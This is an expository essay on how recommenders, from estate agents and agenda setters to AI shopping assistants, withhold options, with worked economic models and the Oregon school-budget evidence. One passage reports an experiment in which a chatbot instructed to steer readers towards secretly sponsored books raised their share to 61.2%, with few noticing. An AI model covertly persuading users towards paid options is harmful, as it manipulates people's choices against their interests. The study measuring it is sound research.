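# How recommender systems withhold options, and what it does to the people who choose

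## What does it mean to withhold an option, and when does it harm the chooser?

A recommender system selects a few options from many and shows them to a person, who takes one or none. Search engines, streaming services and AI assistants do this, as do estate agents, hiring committees, and legislatures that send bills to a president for signature. Economists have modelled such situations since the late 1970s, mostly in work on bargaining and delegation, and computer scientists have since studied similar questions about algorithms. The person makes the final choice, but only from the options on the list, and whoever draws up the list may have different goals.

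ChatGPT's shopping feature is an everyday example of withholding options. A user who asks for a dog costume gets a row of products with pictures and prices. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, says that the row will not necessarily include every available product. If the user has said that she dislikes clowns, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes. According to the page, this can be a mistake, since she might have been open to one. She can ask for an adjustment, but only if she realizes that something is missing. OpenAI says that the product results are not advertisements and that its partnerships do not influence them, so an omission like this reflects a wrong guess about her taste rather than a conflict of interest.

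For a shopper who relies on an AI agent, two rounds of selection can reduce a very large catalogue to one product, the first by the catalogue's search and the second by the model. In October 2026 the e-commerce company Shopify opened a catalogue of over a billion products to AI shopping agents. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* describes a test in which the writer saved the top 20 results of each search and had three Claude models pick one product from them, 50 times each. For "coffee beans", Opus 5 picked the medium roast 48 times, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews.

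### The parts of the model

The *full set*, X, contains every option that exists. The *recommender*, a person or a piece of software, knows the full set and picks from it a *menu*, M, which may hold many items or only one. The *chooser* sees the menu and either takes an item from it or keeps her *outside option*, o, such as the flat she already rents or the law as it stands before a new bill. *Withholding* means leaving an option off the menu although it exists and the recommender could have shown it. Leaving out a sold-out product is not withholding, but the difference is hard to check. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) points out that a salesperson can always claim an item is out of stock.

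Each party has a utility function, which assigns each option a number for how much that party values it as the final choice. *Misalignment* is a difference between the two parties' rankings, as when an agent on commission prefers the more expensive of two flats and the buyer prefers the cheaper one. In the basic models, the recommender cares only about what the chooser ends up with, so it has a reason to withhold an option only if doing so changes her choice.

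The models differ most in what each party observes. Kartik and colleagues study *private values*, where only the chooser knows what she wants but both parties understand what every option is. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026), only the recommender sees which options are available. When he proposes one, the chooser observes with some probability what each party would get from it. Otherwise, she learns only that a proposal exists.

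Kartik and colleagues assume that the recommender controls the menu, but they also offer a reason why a chooser with private values might not simply demand the full set. A manager may know exactly what sort of candidate she wants but lack the time or expertise to find candidates herself, so she depends on the search committee for names.

In the standard order of moves, the recommender sets the menu and the chooser then responds. Both sides' payoffs can depend on whether the recommender can *commit*, that is, bind itself in advance to a rule about what it will show. Kartik and colleagues allow this. Ali and colleagues do not, and they calculate how much is lost without it. In a worked example with eight available policies and a chooser who can evaluate the proposal one time in four, the recommender's expected payoff is 0.58 and the chooser's is 0.10, where the outside option is worth 0 to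 both. If the recommender could bind itself to propose only policies that benefit both sides, the payoffs would rise to 1.47 and 0.53. Being free to pick any policy leaves the recommender worse off because the chooser anticipates how it will use that freedom. The chooser can also gain by committing herself, for instance by vowing to refuse some proposals that would benefit her in order to draw out better ones.

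### Ranking, advice and persuasion

A recommender can influence a choice without withholding anything. It can rank the options so that some are easier to find, advise the chooser to pick a particular one, or try to persuade her by changing what she believes about the items on display. She can still choose any of the other options, and if she read everything and trusted only her own judgement, she would choose as if the recommender had done nothing. But even then she could not pick an option that the recommender withheld, because she would not see it.

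Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effects of ranking and persuasion separately. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. A random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With a search engine that moved sponsored titles towards the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that placed them first in a carousel and described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant difference from the search engine. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants to choose sponsored titles, the share rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias.

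Position had little effect in this setting, while conversation had a large one. The experiment did not test withholding, but it can't rule it out, because a chatbot that fills a carousel also determines which books are left out. The boundary between withholding and ranking is also unclear in practice. A product on the fortieth page of results is formally available, but few shoppers will reach it. The models, however, treat an option as either on the menu or off it.

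### Why removing an option cannot help an ideal chooser

Suppose that the chooser always picks the best item she sees, that looking costs her nothing, and that the menu tells her nothing new about the items on it. The value of a menu M to her is then the utility of the best thing she can get from it, counting the outside option:

V(M) = max { u(x) : x in M or x = o }

Suppose the recommender deletes some items from M, leaving a shorter menu N, and let x\* be her best available option under N. Every item in N is also in M, and the outside option is available in both cases, so she could also pick x\* under M. Hence V(M) is at least u(x\*), which equals V(N), so the deletion cannot make her better off. It leaves her exactly as well off if at least one of her best options under M is still available, and worse off if none is.

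Economists often say that adding options to a menu never makes the chooser worse off. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) holds that the union of two menus is always at least as good as either menu alone, because "flexibility is never harmful".

The same argument applies when the chooser's tastes are uncertain, because a deletion that cannot help her under any particular taste cannot help her on average. But uncertainty means that more deletions can harm her. *Closure operators* (2022) illustrates this with two people, using a model that the economist David Kreps proposed in 1979. Alice can predict perfectly what she will choose, so she cares only about the best item on the menu. Bob may turn out to rank x first or y first, so only a menu with both guarantees him his favourite. A recommender that does not know the chooser's values similarly cannot tell which omissions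 are harmless.

### Harm compared with what?

*Chooser's welfare* here means the value, by her own true preferences, of what she ends up with, minus any burden of looking and deciding. A recommender harms her if it leaves her welfare lower than it would have been otherwise. There are three natural comparisons: choosing from the full set, choosing without a recommender, and taking the outside option.

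Suppose the best flat on the market is worth 10 more to a buyer than its price, but the best one her agent shows her is worth only 7 more. Staying where she is counts as 0. She takes the flat she is shown and gains 7 compared with staying put. She would have gained 10 if she had seen the full set, so by that standard the omission leaves her 3 worse off.

Whether she is better off with the agent than without one depends on how hard it is to search alone. If finding the best flat herself would take time and effort worth 5 to her, she would net 5, so the agent leaves her 2 better off despite hiding the flat she would have liked most. If a good listings website reduces that time and effort to 1, she would net 9 alone, and the same agent with the same menu leaves her 2 worse off.

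Authors do not all judge harm against the same baseline. Ali and colleagues measure payoffs relative to the status quo. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) compare a chooser who picks from an algorithm's shortlist with the same chooser picking alone, and making mistakes, from all the items. They call it "uplift" when every type of user does better with the shortlist. Companies tend to compare their products with the effort of searching unaided. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) presents the product as a replacement for sifting through dozens of sites. That comparison is fair for a shopper who would otherwise have done the sifting, but a buyer's guide can easily improve on her search and still omit the product she would have preferred.

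The full set is the most informative benchmark for judging withholding itself, because it holds the recommender fixed and varies only what it shows. The comparison with solitary search addresses whether to use the recommender at all. The outside option is a very weak benchmark, because an ideal chooser can always refuse, so no menu can leave her worse off than taking the outside option.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used the search engine, but were no more confident that the book suited them. Satisfaction is even less reliable when options are withheld, because a chooser can be content with her pick and never learn of the item that would have suited her better.

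### When the removal argument fails

The argument rests on assumptions that real choosers often violate. The first to fail is usually the assumption that looking through options takes no effort. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) models people who choose how to filter their own options, weighing the greater choice in a larger set against the mental strain of going through it. A shorter list can then be better than a longer one. But effort alone isn't enough to make a longer list worse. The claim that flexibility is never harmful comes from a setting where getting information takes effort, and it holds there because the chooser can ignore the extra items. A longer list hurts her only if skipping those items also takes effort, for example because she has to inspect an item to learn that it wasn't worth inspecting.

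Mistakes can also reverse the result. Song and colleagues give the example of Alice, who must choose among three routes, only the first of which has any value to her. One time in ten she wrongly ranks the second route above the first, so on her own she succeeds 90% of the time. If a map application shows her only the first and third routes, which she never confuses, she succeeds every time. The proof fails here because a *noisy chooser* does not reliably pick the best item in front of her. The gain depends on which route the application withholds. If it had withheld the first route instead of the second, she would have had no route of any value to her.

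Temptation works differently, because the chooser sees the options accurately and still picks against her considered judgement. A person on a diet may prefer a dessert list without cake because she knows she would either order it or spend the meal resisting it.

Finally, the menu itself may tell the chooser something about the options. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) notes that when options are added, people can infer something about the quality of the ones already there. If a trusted friend strikes the bad restaurants off a list, the chooser learns something about those that remain. But inference can also hurt her. In one version of the example by Ali and colleagues, the chooser can never evaluate what the recommender proposes. She accepts the proposal if the recommender had at most three policies available, but refuses if it had four or more, because she then expects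 its pick to be skewed too heavily in its own favour. Both parties are therefore better off with the smaller set of available policies. A *naive chooser*, who takes the menu at face value, would accept in either case.

### An example on a line

A simple version of Kartik and colleagues' model makes these comparisons exact. The options are the points on a line from 0 to 1, which might stand for the size of a budget or the price range of a flat. The outside option is 0 and the recommender's favourite is 1. The chooser's favourite is a point v, and every value of v between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the outcome is a, the chooser loses (a − v)² and the recommender loses (1 − a)², so doubling the distance between the outcome and someone's favourite quadruples their loss. The original model also allows many other distributions of v and other shapes for the recommender's loss.

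The recommender and the chooser both prefer v to anything below it. They disagree only about going above v, which the recommender wants and the chooser does not.

With no menu, the outcome is 0 and the chooser loses v². Her expected loss, found by integrating v² from 0 to 1, is 1/3, and the recommender always loses 1. With every option on the menu, she picks v and loses nothing, and the recommender's expected loss falls to 1/3. So even a recommender whose ideal outcome is 1 does much better by showing every option than by showing none.

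Solitary search lies in between. If uncovering the whole line herself adds c to the chooser's loss, with c no greater than 1, she will search when v² exceeds c and otherwise stay at 0. Her expected loss is then c − (2/3)c^(3/2), or 0.072 when c is 0.09. A menu that gives her a larger expected loss is worse for her than having no recommender, even if it is better than the outside option.

Her expected loss is between 0 and 1/3 for any menu, by the removal argument. Its value depends on how much the recommender knows about v.

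## What does a recommender show when it knows exactly what the chooser wants?

A recommender that knows the chooser's values needs to show her only one option, its favourite among those she prefers to her outside option. Ali and colleagues state this result for a chooser who can evaluate whatever the recommender proposes.

An option is *acceptable* if the chooser likes it at least as much as her outside option. She can always refuse everything, so no menu will get her to take an unacceptable option. The best the recommender can do is therefore to get her to take its favourite acceptable option, y. If it shows only y, she will take y over her outside option.

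Adding options to the menu cannot improve the outcome for the recommender. If the chooser ranks a new option below y, she still takes y. If she ranks it above y, she takes it instead, and the recommender ranks it no higher than y.

We assume that she accepts an item when she is indifferent between it and her outside option. Otherwise, the recommender has to offer something very slightly better. If the recommender prefers her outside option to every item she would accept, it shows her nothing. She doesn't need to trust the recommender, because she can see what y is and judge it for herself.

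### An agent with four flats

Suppose an estate agent knows of four flats and knows what each is worth to a client. If the client rents none of them, the agent gets 0.

| Flat | Value to the chooser | Value to the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | −1 | 10 |

If the client's outside option is worth 0, she would accept A, B or C. The agent likes C best of these, so it shows only C, and she gets 3 instead of the 10 she would get from the full set. If the agent also showed B, she would take B, and the agent's payoff would fall from 9 to 5. The agent could add D without lowering its payoff, because she would refuse D. The menu would look more generous, but she would be no better off.

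Now suppose she has an offer elsewhere worth 5. She would refuse C, so the agent has to choose between A and B, and it shows only B. She gets 7. If the outside offer were worth 8, she would accept only A, so the agent would show her A and she would get 10. She never takes the outside offer, but it determines which flat she sees.

A better outside option never leaves her with a worse result, whatever the numbers in the table. If she would still accept the flat that the agent used to show, the agent still shows it, because a better outside option cannot add to the flats she would accept. If she would no longer accept that flat, it was worth less to her than her new outside option, and she now gets at least the value of that option.

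Adding flats to the full set gives her no such guarantee. If a fifth flat worth 1 to her and 9.5 to the agent comes on the market, the agent will show it instead of C, and her payoff will fall from 3 to 1. If the new flat is worth 9 to her instead of 1, her payoff will rise to 9. If flat A is let to somebody else while her outside option is worth 0, her payoff won't change, because the agent was never going to show her A.

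### How much does a larger full set help?

The effect of a larger full set depends on how the recommender's values relate to the chooser's. Suppose there are n options, the chooser's value for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the recommender's values are unrelated to hers. Her outside option is worth r.

Every acceptable option is worth somewhere between r and 1 to her, with all values in that range equally likely. The recommender picks its favourite among them, but its ranking has nothing to do with hers, so from her point of view the pick is a random draw from the acceptable options. Its expected value to her is halfway between r and 1:

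(1 + r)/2

The number of options does not appear in this formula and affects only the chance that at least one option is acceptable. The chance that none is acceptable is rⁿ, about 1% with nine options and an outside option worth 0.6. In the other 99% of cases she expects 0.8, and she would expect the same if the full set had a thousand options. If her outside option were worth 0.8 instead of 0.6, she would expect 0.9.

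If the chooser could see every option, a larger selection would help her, because the best of n options has an expected value of n/(n + 1). That is 0.9 with nine options and 0.99 with 99. The recommender therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of a larger selection for itself.

Unrelated values are a middle case. If the recommender ranks the options in reverse order to the chooser and her outside option is worth 0, the recommender shows her the worst of the n options, which has an expected value of 1/(n + 1). The table compares the three cases for an outside option worth 0.

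| Options in the full set | Same ranking as the chooser | Unrelated ranking | Opposite ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Ali and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for conflicting interests. They assume that the options the recommender likes best would harm the chooser, and that its favourites among the acceptable ones give her almost no gain. Then her expected gain over the outside option shrinks towards zero as the number of available options grows, because the recommender can more easily find one that she will only just accept.

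### The agenda setter

The best-known model of a fully informed recommender comes from the study of local government. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters must approve in a referendum. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law. The official, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows the voters' preferences, and therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept instead of the fallback.

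Many earlier models predicted that voters would get the budget preferred by the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. That prediction depends on competition between proposals. When only one party can make a proposal, the median voter cannot get her favourite budget by rejecting others, because nobody will put it on the ballot.

The budget that voters approve then depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it further can raise the approved budget but never reduce it, since anyone who would accept a large budget over a poor fallback would also accept it over a worse one. Most voters may therefore be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without their approval than if it needs approval for every tax, a result that Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If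 schools get no money without voter approval, the setter can threaten to close them, but a guaranteed minimum budget weakens that threat.

They also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, so the department proposes a more expensive one. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, provided a new one is worth building at all. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper replacement to the one they approve.

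### Evidence from Oregon

Oregon's school districts were a good test of this theory because the law tied each district's fallback budget to what it had spent in 1916. Fallbacks therefore varied widely, and were zero in some districts, for reasons that had little to do with a superintendent's current plans.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports that models which include the fallback explain spending better than the standard median-voter model. The setter's threat was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. But the data show that setters did not have full information. A fully informed setter would leave the decisive voter just indifferent, and every proposal would narrowly pass. In 1971, voters in 42 of the 111 sampled districts rejected the first proposal, and four districts needed four attempts. Because the law allowed repeated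 votes, a setter might have started with a high spending proposal and gambled on a favourable turnout, but that too makes sense only if the setter could not predict the result.

A later change in the law provided a more direct test of whether a better outside option protects voters. From 1987 through 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in dollar terms if voters rejected its proposed budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that this guarantee sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

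This protection can fail when a group makes the choice and the setter can make several proposals in a row. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature in which each successful proposal becomes the new status quo. In a broad class of settings, the setter gets its favourite policy whatever the initial default, even though the voters look ahead. A different majority can approve each step, so a voter can end up with a result she would have refused at the start. A single chooser who looks ahead can always refuse a path that would leave her worse off than her outside option.

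### Solving the line example

The earlier example shows how the gains from full information are divided. Its options lie on a line, with the outside option at 0, the recommender's favourite at 1 and the chooser's at v. Kartik and colleagues note that their model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's if both parties know v.

The chooser loses v² if she keeps the outside option and (a − v)² if she accepts an offer of a. She therefore accepts any offer up to 2v, which is as far above her favourite, v, as 0 is below it. The best offer for the recommender is the one closest to 1 that she will accept, so it offers the smaller of 2v and 1.

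If v is 0.3, the offer is 0.6. The chooser would lose 0.09 whether she accepts or refuses, so she is indifferent. The same is true of every chooser whose v is at most 1/2, so the recommender takes the whole gain from the agreement. If v is 0.8, the offer is 1, and she loses 0.04 by accepting, compared with 0.64 by refusing. Every chooser with v above 1/2 gains 2v − 1, because the recommender has already reached its favourite option and has no reason to push further. Among these choosers, only one with v = 1 gets exactly what she wants.

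When every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chooser's expected loss is 1/12. Choosers with v below 1/2 lose v², which contributes 1/24, and those with v above 1/2 lose (1 − v)², which contributes another 1/24. The recommender loses (1 − 2v)² when v is below 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 1/6.

| | Chooser's expected loss | Recommender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No menu | 1/3 | 1 |
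| One option, v known | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Every option shown | 0 | 1/3 |

Knowing v lets the recommender halve its loss compared with showing everything. Choosers still do much better on average than with no menu, but all of that improvement goes to those with v above 1/2.

The chooser accepts every offer in this model. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, also say that a fully informed proposer targets the other party precisely and faces no vetoes. Precise targeting gives some choosers a reason to hide their tastes. A chooser with v = 0.6 gets an offer of 1, but if the recommender estimated her v as 0.4, it would offer 0.8, which is closer to what she wants. For this reason, a recommender that does not know v may need a longer menu.

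Being able to search for herself helps the chooser even if she never does it. Suppose, as before, that uncovering the whole line herself adds 0.09 to her loss. If she has to choose between searching and using the recommender, she does slightly better by searching, with an expected loss of 0.072 compared with 0.083. But if she can see the recommender's offer first and still search afterwards, she will refuse any offer that would leave her with a loss above 0.09. The recommender then has to keep its offer within 0.3 of her favourite, so she always accepts without searching, and her expected loss falls to 0.054.

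### A recommender that wants what the chooser wants

Now suppose the recommender shares the chooser's preferences. It again needs only a single-item menu, which now contains her favourite from the full set. The estate agent shows only flat A, and the client gets 10. On the line, the recommender offers v and she loses nothing. If looking through options takes effort, she is better off with this menu than with the full set, because she gets the same result without the work.

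Song and colleagues treat perfect personalization as a limiting case in which each person has an algorithm that fully shares her preferences. A single algorithm that serves people with different tastes cannot be aligned with all of them.

An aligned agent shows only flat A, while a self-interested one shows only flat C. Both hide three of the four flats, so the number of hidden options does not measure harm. Acceptance rates do not measure it either, because clients accept every offer from both agents.

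The client also can't tell from the flat she is shown which kind of agent she has. Suppose she sees only C, which is worth 3 to her. A self-interested agent would show her C if all four flats were available, but so would an aligned agent if A and B were already let. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know what else was available or what the agent wants, for example whether it earns a higher commission on C.

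On the line, by contrast, she knows that every point from 0 to 1 is available. If her favourite is 0.3 and the only offer is 0.6, she knows that the recommender does not share her preferences. But knowing this does not by itself get her a better offer, because her alternative is still 0.

Comparing menus under different outside options can reveal more. Romer and Rosenthal's proposed test for Oregon uses a similar idea, that the fallback should not affect the outcome when proposals compete. In the example with four flats, an aligned agent shows A whether the client's outside option is worth 0 or 5, while a self-interested agent shows C when it is worth 0 and B when it is worth 5. If a better flat appears as soon as the client gets a better offer elsewhere, she has some reason to suspect that the agent was holding it back, although it may have just come on the market. If the agent keeps showing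 the same flat, that proves little, because a self-interested agent would still show C if her outside offer were worth 2. She cannot run the test by bluffing, because a fully informed agent knows what her outside option is worth.

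## What does it show when the chooser's values are hidden from it?

Suppose the estate agent does not know whether its client has another offer. It thinks she is equally likely to have none or to have one worth 5 to her. As before, flat B is worth 7 to her and 5 to the agent, and flat C is worth 3 to her and 9 to the agent. If the agent shows only C, she will accept only if she has no other offer, so the agent expects 4.5. If it shows only B, she will accept either way, and the agent gets 5. It therefore shows B, and a client with no other offer gets 7 instead of the 3 she would get from an agent that knew she had none.

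The agent still needs to show her only one flat, because it knows how she ranks them. She would take either her favourite or nothing from any longer list, so the agent could show her that flat alone. A longer list helps the agent only if it does not know her ranking, since clients with different tastes may then choose different flats from the same list.

### A chooser with unknown tastes

Kartik and colleagues study this problem on the line used earlier, with the outside option at 0, the recommender's favourite at 1 and the chooser's favourite at v. Both parties have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning each has one favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Only the chooser knows v, but the recommender knows how likely each value is and can commit to a menu. No money changes hands, so the recommender cannot pay the chooser to accept something she dislikes.

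A shop can fit this model. Suppose a product of quality a costs a²/2, and a customer with taste v values it at va. Her gain from buying it, va − a²/2, is greatest at a = v and falls with the square of the distance between a and v. The salesperson earns a higher commission on better products. A customer with v = 0.4 who sees only the best product, at a = 1, would lose 0.1 by buying it, so she leaves.

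The recommender never loses by putting its own favourite on the menu, because the chooser either ignores it or takes it, which is exactly what the recommender wants. The recommender also doesn't need any option below 0 or above 1. The difficult decision is which options in between to include. If it adds an option a, some choosers who would have refused everything will accept a, but others who would have taken something higher will take a instead.

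### The line example with hidden values

Suppose again that every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely and that both parties' losses are squared distances. If the recommender can show only one option, a, the chooser accepts it when v is at least a/2. The recommender loses 1 if she refuses and (1 − a)² if she accepts, so its expected loss is

a/2 + (1 − a/2)(1 − a)²

This is smallest at a = 2/3, where it equals 11/27, or about 0.407. At that offer, one chooser in three refuses, and the chooser's expected loss is 1/27, or about 0.037. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds the same best offer of 2/3 when v is uniform over a range that also extends below 0.

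The recommender can do better at once by adding every option above 2/3. Choosers with v above 2/3 move up to their favourites, which both sides prefer, and nobody else changes her choice. The result is an *interval menu*, which holds every option from some minimum c up to 1. What a chooser takes from it depends on v:

| Chooser's favourite, v | What she takes |
|---|---|
| Below c/2 | Her outside option, 0 |
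| Between c/2 and c | The minimum, c |
| Between c and 1 | Her favourite, v |
| Above 1 | The recommender's favourite, 1 |

The last row does not arise in this example, but the general model allows it. Adding up the losses over all values of v gives an expected loss of 1/3 + c³/6 for the recommender and c³/12 for the chooser. Both are smallest when c is 0, so the recommender's best interval menu is full delegation, which offers every option from 0 to 1.

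| | Recommender's expected loss | Chooser's expected loss | Share who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 shown | 0.500 | 0.083 | 1/2 |
| Only 2/3 shown | 0.407 | 0.037 | 1/3 |
| Everything from 2/3 to 1 shown | 0.383 | 0.025 | 1/3 |
| Everything shown | 0.333 | 0 | None |
| v known, one option shown | 0.167 | 0.083 | None |

To see why gaps in the menu hurt the recommender, suppose it removes all the options between two points a distance g apart. Choosers whose favourites lay in the gap go to the nearer edge. Half move down and half move up, so the average outcome stays the same, but the outcomes are more spread out. With squared losses, that spread raises the recommender's loss by g³/6 and the chooser's by g³/12. Adding an option inside a gap splits it into two smaller gaps, and the cubes of their widths add up to less than the cube of the original width, so both sides gain. The same is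 true if the full set contains only a few points on the line, as long as the recommender's favourite is one of them.

Hiding v therefore reduces the chooser's expected loss from 1/12 to 0 and makes the recommender worse off. If the recommender can make only one offer, hiding v still helps choosers on average, but it hurts some of them. If v is above 5/6, a recommender with access to v would offer 1, which is closer to what the chooser wants than the 2/3 she is offered when v is hidden.

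Letting the chooser speak before the recommender makes a single offer brings only part of the benefit of a menu. In a 1989 model by the economist Steven Matthews, the chooser can threaten to refuse before the recommender decides what to offer. In the line example, choosers with v below about 0.79 make the threat and get an offer of about 0.59, while the rest get an offer of 1. The recommender's expected loss is then 0.379 and the chooser's is 0.023. Kartik and colleagues note that the recommender would like to commit to a lower offer in response to threats, because fewer choosers would then refuse. Its best commitment here would be 0.5, but its expected loss would still be 0.375, more than under full delegation.

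### Everything, a range, or only the favourite

Full delegation is best for the recommender whenever its losses grow at least in proportion to distance and higher values of v between 0 and 1 are no more likely than lower ones. If lower values are more likely, removing a range of options moves more choosers down than up, so outcomes become riskier and lower on average.

The recommender may still show everything if higher values are more likely, provided that it dislikes risk enough. Kartik and colleagues prove that full delegation is optimal if the following expression never falls as v goes from 0 to 1:

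κF(v) − u′(v)f(v)

Here f(v) is the density of choosers at v, F(v) is the share with favourites at or below v, and u′(v) is how much the recommender gains from a slightly higher outcome. The constant κ is the smallest curvature of the recommender's utility function between 0 and 1, and is 0 if its loss is proportional to distance. In the line example the expression is 2v − 2(1 − v), or 4v − 2, which increases with v. The condition is also necessary if the recommender's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two.

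This result also requires some choosers to have favourites at, or arbitrarily close to, the outside option. If the lowest possible v were 0.2, every chooser would accept 0.4, so the recommender would have no reason to show anything lower.

At the other extreme, the recommender may show only its own favourite. This is optimal, for instance, if its loss is proportional to distance and higher values of v are more likely. Removing the options in between then moves more choosers up than down, and only the average choice matters to the recommender. A recommender with squared losses would never show only its favourite. If it offered 0.98 instead of 1, it would lose only 0.0004 on each chooser who accepted, and it would win over those with v between 0.49 and 0.5, on each of whom it would otherwise lose 1.

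An interval menu covers the cases in between, where most choosers have moderate tastes. Kartik and colleagues show that some interval menu is optimal if the recommender's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two, and the density of v is *log-concave*. A log-concave density is one whose logarithm is concave, so it can't have a second peak. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all have log-concave densities.

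For example, suppose values of v near 1/2 are three times as likely as values near 0 or 1, with the density changing steadily in between, and the recommender's loss is the outcome's distance from 1. The average outcome is 0.5 whether the recommender shows everything or only its favourite. The recommender's best interval starts at about 0.77 and raises the average to 0.525. A chooser with v = 0.9 gets what she wants, one with v = 0.6 chooses 0.77, and one with v = 0.3 refuses. About a third of choosers refuse everything. The chooser's expected squared loss is 0.047, compared with 0 when the recommender shows the full set.

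If tastes cluster at both ends instead, the recommender's best menu may no longer be an interval. When loss is proportional to distance, that menu may contain a range of options near 0 and the recommender's own favourite, with nothing in between. A shop whose customers mostly want either something basic or something excellent might hide its mid-range products so that more customers buy the best one.

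A recommender can sometimes do better by offering lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, than with any menu of certain options. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a judicial nominee with a thin record, whose views neither the president nor the Senate can be sure of. Such an option can attract choosers with moderate tastes without drawing away those who would otherwise accept the recommender's favourite. But under the conditions given above for full delegation and interval menus, adding lotteries would not help the recommender.

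### Why closer preferences can mean less choice

A more risk-averse recommender will show a wider range, because it loses more from a refusal. In the example with moderate tastes, changing its loss from plain distance to squared distance lowers the start of the best interval from 0.77 to 0.25. The share of choosers who refuse then drops from about 34% to 8%.

The same reasoning applies to criminal charges. If murder is the only charge, a jury must convict of murder or acquit. The American doctrine of lesser-included offences lets the jury convict of a lesser crime that the prosecutor did not charge, such as manslaughter. In the model, this amounts to full delegation. The doctrine can hurt a prosecutor who could otherwise pick any set of charges, and it never helps him. It makes no difference if he is so worried about an acquittal that he would have offered the jury every charge anyway.

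The second, less intuitive finding is that, among interval menus, the recommender gives the chooser less choice when her preferences are more likely to be close to its own. Refusal is then less likely, so the recommender has less reason to compromise. Kartik and colleagues define closer preferences by a *likelihood-ratio* shift, in which every higher value of v becomes more likely relative to every lower one.

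Suppose, for example, that in one population of choosers, values of v near 0 are three times as likely as values near 1, with a steady decline in between, and that in a second population the proportions are reversed. The recommender's loss is again the plain distance from 1. It shows the first population everything, and everyone gets her favourite. It shows the second population only its own favourite, and the chooser's expected squared loss is 1/12, even though the average v is closer to the recommender's ideal, at 0.58 instead of 0.42. A chooser with v = 0.6 gets 0.6 in the first population and 1 in the second, so her result depends on the values the recommender expects in her population. In the shop, if wealthier customers tend to want higher quality, the salesperson shows them fewer products.

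This reverses a standard result about delegation to experts. In work following Bengt Holmström's 1977 thesis, a principal lets an agent choose because the agent knows something that affects which action is best for the principal. A firm might let a manager set investment levels because she knows which projects are promising. The principal limits the agent's choices because their preferences differ, so an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's generally gets more freedom.

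*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) gives an example in which the agent's ideal action, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal is s − β, where β measures the agent's bias. With squared losses, the principal lets the agent choose any action up to 1 − 2β. A bias of 0.1 therefore leaves the agent a range from 0 to 0.8, and a bias of 0.4 leaves a range from 0 to 0.2. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the principal gains nothing from letting the agent choose. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, by contrast, the recommender's ideal does not depend on what the chooser knows, so the recommender gives her a choice only because she can refuse.

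Both reasons can operate at once, which makes the prediction hard to test. In 2007 the US Congress passed a bill funding the war in Iraq that set an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing troops. President George W. Bush vetoed it. Congress did not have the votes to override him, so it passed a new version with vague metrics in place of the deadline, which gave him more discretion. Kartik and colleagues take this as a case in which a president who disagreed with Congress gained discretion through the threat of a veto. But Congress may also give presidents discretion because the executive branch knows more about how to carry out laws. And if Congress had asked the president beforehand which of several strict bills he would sign, the text of the law would not show that he had been given a choice.

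The result also depends on how the distribution shifts. Kartik and colleagues report that some other shifts towards the recommender's favourite can lead it to show more options. Improving the outside option has no predictable effect either. If the outside option rises past the most common value of v, the density may decrease with v over the whole remaining range, and a recommender that showed only its favourite may then show everything above the new outside option.

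### How much depends on the assumptions?

The chooser's advantage depends heavily on knowing her own tastes. Kim and colleagues study a case in which neither side knows v at first and the recommender can provide information about it. With squared losses, a chooser who learns nothing more will accept any offer up to twice the average value of v. In the line example the average is 1/2, so she accepts the recommender's favourite, 1. The recommender loses nothing, and she expects to lose 1/3, the same as if she kept her outside option. If she knew v and the recommender did not, she would lose nothing.

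In that example, the recommender gains nothing by telling her about her tastes. If v could be well below 0, it might gain by telling her whether her favourite lies above some cut-off, because ruling out the lowest values would make her willing to accept more. A single offer would still be enough, even though she would then know something about v that the recommender might not.

The chooser does not need to know the full set of options, as long as she can judge every item on the menu. If she cannot, she has to consider why the recommender selected those items, and the argument for full delegation no longer applies as it stands.

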